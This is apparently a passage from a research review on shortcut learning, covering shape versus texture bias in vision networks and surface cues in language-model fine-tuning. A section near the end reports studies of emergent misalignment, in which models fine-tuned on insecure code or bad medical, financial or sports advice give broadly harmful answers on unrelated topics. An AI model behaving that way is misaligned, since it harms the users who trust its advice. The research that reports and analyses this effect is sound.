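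Models with higher scores also gave more weight to the foreground than to the background and were more robust to noise. A network that recognises the arrangement of a bird's parts may rely less on the water behind it, but a correlation across models with different training data can't establish causation.

### Shading and viewpoint

An outline filled with a flat texture lacks the shading that reveals a real object's form in depth. Cutler and colleagues asked whether networks favour texture partly because the usual tests omit this shading. They took 100 three-dimensional computer models from ten categories, rendered each from 12 angles, and covered each view with 100 textures. This produced 120,000 images with shading and 120,000 in which only the outline showed the object's shape. They tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin.

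On average, the networks gave the shape's category for 35% of the outline images and the texture's category for 27%. With shading, the figures were 46% and 19%, and the shape-bias score rose from 56% to 70%. Only about half of that rise comes from better recognition of shapes, because the score would have reached 46/(46 + 27), or 63%, if the texture answers had stayed at 27%. The rest comes from the drop in texture answers.

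The 125 participants did much better than the networks, recognising 87% of shapes from the outline alone and 92% with shading. But they were told to name the shape and ignore the texture, while the networks just classified each image, so the experiment compares people's ability to recognise shapes with the networks' preference for shape or texture. Cutler and colleagues point out that every network would score below people even if all its texture answers counted as correct shape answers.

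That doesn't settle how well a network could use shape if trained to, since it may encode shape information that its last layer barely uses. Retraining only the last layer of ViT on shaded images, with the shape's category as the label, raised its accuracy on shaded images from 62% to 98%, and its accuracy on outlines reached 83%. This shows that ViT already encoded much of the shape information. Retraining the whole network brought accuracy above 97% in every condition.

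These figures probably overstate how well the retrained network would recognise new objects. It trained on 80% of the shaded images, and the final test used the full set. All the images come from the same 100 models, so the network had already seen nearly every view of every object in other textures. In one variant, it trained only on typical views, from the front or side, and still correctly classified 97% of the outlines seen from behind. It could do this without representing objects in three dimensions, because an object's outline from directly behind is roughly the mirror image of its outline from the front.

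Shading improved people's accuracy only for unusual views, from 85% to 94%. For typical views, their accuracy was 95% with or without it. Networks gained more from shading in typical views (12 percentage points) than in unusual ones (8). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

The human result is weaker evidence than it appears, because people had almost no room to improve on typical views. The networks had room to improve on both kinds of view, so their smaller gain on unusual views needs another explanation. A plausible one is a lack of such views in the training photographs. After its last layer was retrained on typical views, however, ViT gained slightly more from shading on unusual views (14.5 points) than on typical ones (12.2 points). The original pattern may therefore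 depend on how the last layer weights the evidence as well as on what the network encodes.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

Two larger comparisons removed most of the surface information instead of replacing it. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind was filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but removed the usual overall outline.

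When only the silhouette was informative, the networks consistently did worse than people. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Matching that whole pattern is a stricter standard than the Configural Shape Score, on which the best models came close to people. A model that doesn't match it may still be able to use shape, because it might recognise silhouettes well but differ from people on isolated textures. The consistent deficit on silhouettes is more direct evidence about how well the networks can use shape.

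*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) examined contour integration, the ability to join separate line fragments into a continuous edge, as people do when they recognise an object from a dashed drawing. Recognising an outline may depend on this ability. The study used images of objects broken into disconnected fragments, at many levels of difficulty. According to *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), the test covered 50 people, 1,038 networks and 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels.

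People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, but most of the networks performed close to chance. The study also links contour integration to better object recognition and greater robustness to image distortions. The difference therefore matters for more than likeness to people, because a network that can complete a broken outline has more information to use when noise or blur hides the surface.

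Networks that perform poorly on such images may be able to improve with further training. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects do not integrate contours as people do, but can learn to when trained further on that task. Ordinary photographs usually contain enough other evidence to identify the object, so standard training may do little to develop this ability.

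### Whether scale closes the gap

"Scale" can mean a larger network, more training data or a more accurate model, and these do not have the same effect. In the suppression test, the vision transformer kept 64% of its accuracy with 36 shuffled squares, DeiT, another transformer, kept 73%, and the CLIP version kept 76%, although each had about 87 million parameters. In the anagram test, two transformers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy scored 24% and 78%. Parameter count and accuracy on a standard benchmark are therefore weak predictors of whether a network uses the same cues as people.

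The amount of training data seems to matter more. Cutler and colleagues note that it is a major factor in contour integration. In their own experiment, ViT, which favoured texture least, had trained on around 300 times as many images as Swin, which favoured texture most. But ViT's attention also covers the whole image, while Swin's works within local windows, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of attention.

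The training objective may also affect which features a network uses. The models that scored highest on the anagram test learned from captions or without labels. Training with a label such as "wolf" rewards any cue that separates wolves from the other categories, and fur may be enough. A caption can describe several objects and how they relate, so training with captions may reward more complete use of the image. Doshi and colleagues suggest that objectives requiring consistency across the whole image encourage networks to use overall form. But these models also trained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the objective from that of the data in this test.

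In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) evaluated networks trained on sequences of images from different viewpoints, together with information about the viewer's own motion. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. The kind of training data appears to be decisive in this case. A person moving around an object gets similar information, which a collection of unrelated photographs does not contain.

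Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes only from earlier to later layers, are biased toward texture because of their architecture, and that neither more data nor better augmentation will fix this. Kayyam also attributes much of the apparent conflict in the literature to differences in method.

The anagram results support part of this argument, since the highest scores all belong to transformers. The ResNet-50's improvement in Burgert and colleagues' test is not strong evidence against it, because a network can do well on shuffled squares without using overall form. However, the retraining results for contour integration are hard to reconcile with the claim that convolutional networks need a new architecture to learn relations between distant parts. Architecture probably affects how readily a network learns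 overall form, while the data and objective affect whether learning it improves performance on the training task. A transformer can also fail to learn it, as the one that scored 24% did.

Evidence also suggests that the remaining gap is not just due to a shortage of examples. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) reports that preschool children recognised objects much better than state-of-the-art vision models, though they have seen far fewer labelled pictures. Lu and colleagues, who imitated the development of human vision in training, similarly say that a striking mismatch with human vision has persisted despite dramatic scaling.

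For general models that accept both images and text, success at naming objects is a poor guide to other visual abilities. University of Auckland researchers gave clinical vision tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (February 2026) reported that the models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. Newer versions may do better. Still, accurate labels alone don't show that a model has human-like perception, because it can name a familiar object from many different cues but must rely on shape alone to compare two unfamiliar shapes.

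These models also make preference harder to define. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) cites work by Gavrikov and co-authors in which the wording of a prompt changed which cues such models relied on. The same weights can therefore give different shape-bias scores, depending on the prompt. People in Cutler and colleagues' experiment could also switch from naming shapes to naming textures when instructed, although they were much less accurate with textures. However, Qwen3-VL-Thinking's errors on Waterbirds suggest that instructing a model to use one cue doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the other.

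## Evidence from language models

In text, the intended feature is usually grammatical or semantic, and it competes with surface cues such as a sentence's words, word order, length, or pattern of parts of speech. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a well-known failure of BERT, an early language model, at judging whether one sentence implies another. BERT took "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two contain the same words. That cue had given the right answer for 90% of the training pairs with such overlap. Yet simple classifiers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT encoded the information it needed but did not use it.

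Language models first learn to predict words in a large collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then learn a particular task from examples in a prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Pretraining could help by making the intended feature more available. It could also make the model prefer that feature over surface cues that are just as available. Nearly all the evidence below concerns robustness to a change of setting.

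### Training on ambiguous data

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned models on data that a surface rule and a grammatical rule fit equally well, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. In one of their 20 tasks, the grammatical rule is that the main verb has the "-ing" form, and the surface rule is that the sentence contains "the". A simplified version looks like this:

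| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Some cats were chasing the mouse | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats chased a mouse | No | No | 0 |
| Test | Some cats were chasing a mouse | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | Some cats chased the mouse | No | Yes | 0 |

A model gets every test sentence right if it learned the grammatical rule and every one wrong if it learned the surface rule. The real sentences also contain other verbs, so the model has to find the main verb.

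Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published version, trained on about 30 billion. In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most models learned both surface and grammatical features almost perfectly, except that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the four grammatical features poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, only the published model followed the grammatical rule with any regularity. It often did so even when "the" predicted the label perfectly, but it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

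They then replaced a few of the 10,000 training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these counterexamples:

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly won with none |

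These amounts are now mainly of historical interest, since OLMo-2, a family of open models that appears below, was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The last row also comes from a single model, which another team had trained on a wider mix of text. The outcome depended on the surface cue. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without counterexamples, but capital letters had a strong effect.

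Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early but need far more text to learn to rely on them. The controls don't fully establish this, because they measure whether a model can learn a feature, not how easily. A model with little pretraining might eventually learn to detect the main verb but still learn to detect "the" much sooner. More pretraining could then change which feature the model relies on just by narrowing that gap.

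### Predicting which feature wins

Lovering and colleagues measured the gap by training each model to detect one feature at a time and counting the bits this took, with the same prequential coding that Marty and colleagues later used for digits. They call a feature that takes few bits highly extractable. They then built 20 fine-tuning datasets of 2,000 examples, each with a different pair of features. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun before the verb is singular.

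At first, the two features always occurred together. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the examples with sentences that had the shortcut but not the intended feature. For each pair of features, they recorded the smallest share of these counterexamples that brought the model close to perfect performance.

The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even without counterexamples. In most cases, the relative ease of extracting the two features predicted the outcome better than the ease of extracting either one alone.

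This matches the effect of availability in the planted-feature experiments, and it suggests that pretraining helps by changing which features are easy to extract. But the finding is a correlation, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Their measure of extractability is also close to what it predicts, since it is based on how quickly the same model learns each feature by itself.

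Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern when they trained with rewards instead of labels. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. In three tasks with increasingly hard intended features, the model needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples before it stopped following the shortcut. Even when GPT-2 stopped following the shortcut, it did not always learn the intended feature. In most tasks, it did not reliably earn high rewards on prompts that had the intended feature without the shortcut.

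*Think Twice* (2023) reports that larger models with more pretraining generally relied less on shortcuts in question answering. Flan-T5, which was trained on many tasks, relied on shortcuts only slightly more than people do. T0 was also trained on many tasks, but it relied on shortcuts more than models fine-tuned on a single biased dataset did.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as a training set. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that two features explained equally well, then asked them to label texts for which the two features predicted different labels. For instance, if the examples are positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, the model's label for a positive restaurant review shows whether it is using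 sentiment or topic.

Si and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with a version also trained to follow instructions. Both strongly favoured sentiment over cues such as length or punctuation. The models differed on pairs of sentences, where the standard task is to judge whether the first implies the second. The table shows the share of answers that followed the competing cue, where 50% means no preference.

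| Competing cue | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Sentence length | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Words such as "not" | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Pretraining on a very large amount of text was not enough to make the original model follow the implication consistently. The instruction-trained model did better, perhaps because its extra training included similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

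Si and colleagues then tried to make the instruction-trained model use the competing cue. Naming the labels after the two genres raised its use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. But telling the model to use word overlap did not help, and it followed overlap in only 51.9% of cases even when half of the 16 examples contradicted the implication rule. On reviews, it kept following sentiment even when instructions and examples favoured punctuation.

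This model is biased towards the features that tasks are usually about, regardless of which feature the user intends. The bias would therefore be unhelpful to anyone who wants to sort reviews by punctuation.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious surface cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, always used its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with altered wording and with patterns from other subjects.

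| Wording | 1B model, usual pattern | 1B model, another subject's pattern | 13B model, usual pattern | 13B model, another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Reversing the meaning of key words made almost no difference, but borrowing another subject's pattern roughly halved accuracy. The larger model handled paraphrases better but was just as sensitive to borrowed patterns. Random words in the right pattern mostly failed, so the pattern alone was not enough.

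The models' reliance on the pattern was reasonable given their training data. Shaib and colleagues used neutral phrases such as "a fundamental association with", so the pattern was often the only clue to which fact about a person or place was the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows how strongly fine-tuning can tie a pattern to a subject, but not that the models relied on the pattern when a better cue was available.

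Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task about the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate on patterns they classed as known and 48% accurate on others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But they classed a pattern as known if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Any difficult pattern would fall into the other group, so this sorting explains part of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o's training data contained these patterns. In a further experiment, sentence patterns affected whether models refused requests.

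More varied data may prevent such shortcuts. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work by Kawata and co-authors in which transformers trained on varied data learned to retrieve information by its content, while those trained on less varied data relied on its position.

A model can learn a shortcut alongside the intended feature. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that answer questions about videos learned to guess answers from the text alone, regardless of the amount of data or the underlying model. On one benchmark, fine-tuning also increased how much the video improved their answers. On an unfamiliar question format, however, the shortcut replaced part of their use of the video.

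### Current models and unstated conditions

Later models still have trouble when an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated condition. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a question that spread online in February 2026: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds that seven open models gave to "walk" over "drive". The log-odds fell with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, but started lower. If the models had applied the condition as a strict requirement, they would have favoured "drive" at every distance. Instead, six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh was right at every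 distance because it had only a weak tendency to recommend walking.

The same additive form appears in a model of shortcuts by Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. If the shortcut s and the relevant content are independent once the label is known, a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly has

log-odds = log-odds from the content + log(P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)).

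Suppose that "he" appears in 80% of surgeons' biographies and 20% of nurses', and that the job description alone gives a 30% chance that the person is a surgeon. With "he", the second term is log 4 and the chance rises to 63%, while "she" lowers it to 10%. These are the best predictions for the training data, and they become wrong only when the association between gender and job changes. The car wash example is different, because no distance can outweigh the need to bring the car.

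A model can answer correctly without noticing the condition, for example by always recommending driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the condition. In one pair, the edit changes the object from a couch to a lamp.

| | Cautious choice when the condition applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
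| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The stronger models responded to the condition in most pairs, and one matched people. The human scores are slightly inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs to keep. Newer models may do better. All ten models tested made the cautious choice when they had no reason to more often than they missed a condition that applied, so testing only the first question of each pair would have overrated them all.

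### General and narrow solutions

Narrowly harmful fine-tuning data is another example of ambiguous training data. Betley and co-authors found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and co-authors produced the same effect in 2025 with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. A model could fit the medical data by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by giving harmful answers in general. Both rules fit the training examples but lead to different answers to unrelated questions.

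Soligo, Turner and co-authors argued in 2026 that the general solution is easier to reach. Ordinary fine-tuning led to it, so to get a narrow solution for comparison they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. This worked, so the model was able to learn the narrow rule. They compared how well each solution fitted the training data for a given size of change to the model, and how much the fit worsened when they added noise to that change. The general solution fitted better and was more stable.

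Both rules predict the training answers, yet training consistently selects the general one. A plausible reason is that pretraining has already given the model a feature for harmful content on any subject. Fine-tuning can learn the general rule by strengthening that feature, while learning the narrow rule also requires switching it off outside medicine. The margin account would predict the same choice, since it holds that training favours the solution that needs the smallest weights. The example also shows that a bias toward general features can produce unintended behaviour.

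*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) questions how broadly the general solution applies. The researchers fine-tuned models on the harmful datasets and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Answers tended to be less harmful the farther a prompt was from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The analysis averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so single prompts would follow the trend less closely.

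Misalignment depended on the form of the data as well as its content, and was 52.5% lower on average when the same material was presented as code instead of advice. Soligo and co-authors had earlier found that training on different harmful datasets shifted models' activations in nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77) but unrelated ones for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In a model trained on medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

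So fine-tuning seems to select a rule that is broader than the training subject but still tied to similar prompts. This doesn't contradict the finding that the narrow rule is harder to reach, which Li, Dai and colleagues did not test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a separate doubt about stability. Training on a few good examples had seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. With lengths equalised, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. However, that result concerns further training on new data, and a solution that withstands noise in the weights may not withstand new training examples.

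### Availability or preference

Most of this evidence is consistent with pretraining only making intended features easier to use. The evidence for a separate preference for those features is weaker. The published RoBERTa did not rely on the word "the", even though it was perfectly predictive and almost certainly easy to detect, but Warstadt and colleagues did not measure how easy each feature was for each model. Instruction-trained GPT-3 had clear preferences, but they stayed the same when the user intended something else.

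Availability in this sense has to mean ease relative to competing features, because a model can encode a feature clearly but make little use of it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), classifiers could identify the type of instruction from the activations of robot-control models with over 99% accuracy, yet the models' behaviour depended much more on the scene. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also found that some shortcuts remained easy to extract from small networks even when they had no relation to the label.

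The best causal evidence is in Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned the models to compute angles between cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on mixtures of the two. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%.

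Training two poor models to match a good model's internal activations, before and during fine-tuning, raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match its outputs before fine-tuning left them at about 7%. A similar transfer worked in Pythia, a family of small language models. So a model's internal representations after pretraining affect which rule it learns later, even if its outputs look the same. But copying a whole layer copies the relative strength of its features, so it would also copy any preference stored there.

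Researchers could separate the two explanations by combining the designs of Warstadt and Lovering. They would save a model at several stages of pretraining and find pairs of features with the same relative extractability at each stage, such as an intended feature that takes twice as many bits to learn as the shortcut. They would then fine-tune each saved version and measure what percentage of the training examples must be counterexamples to the shortcut before the model uses the intended feature. If an early version and a late one both need 1%, availability explains the choice. If the late one needs only 0.1%, pretraining has also given it a preference for the intended feature.
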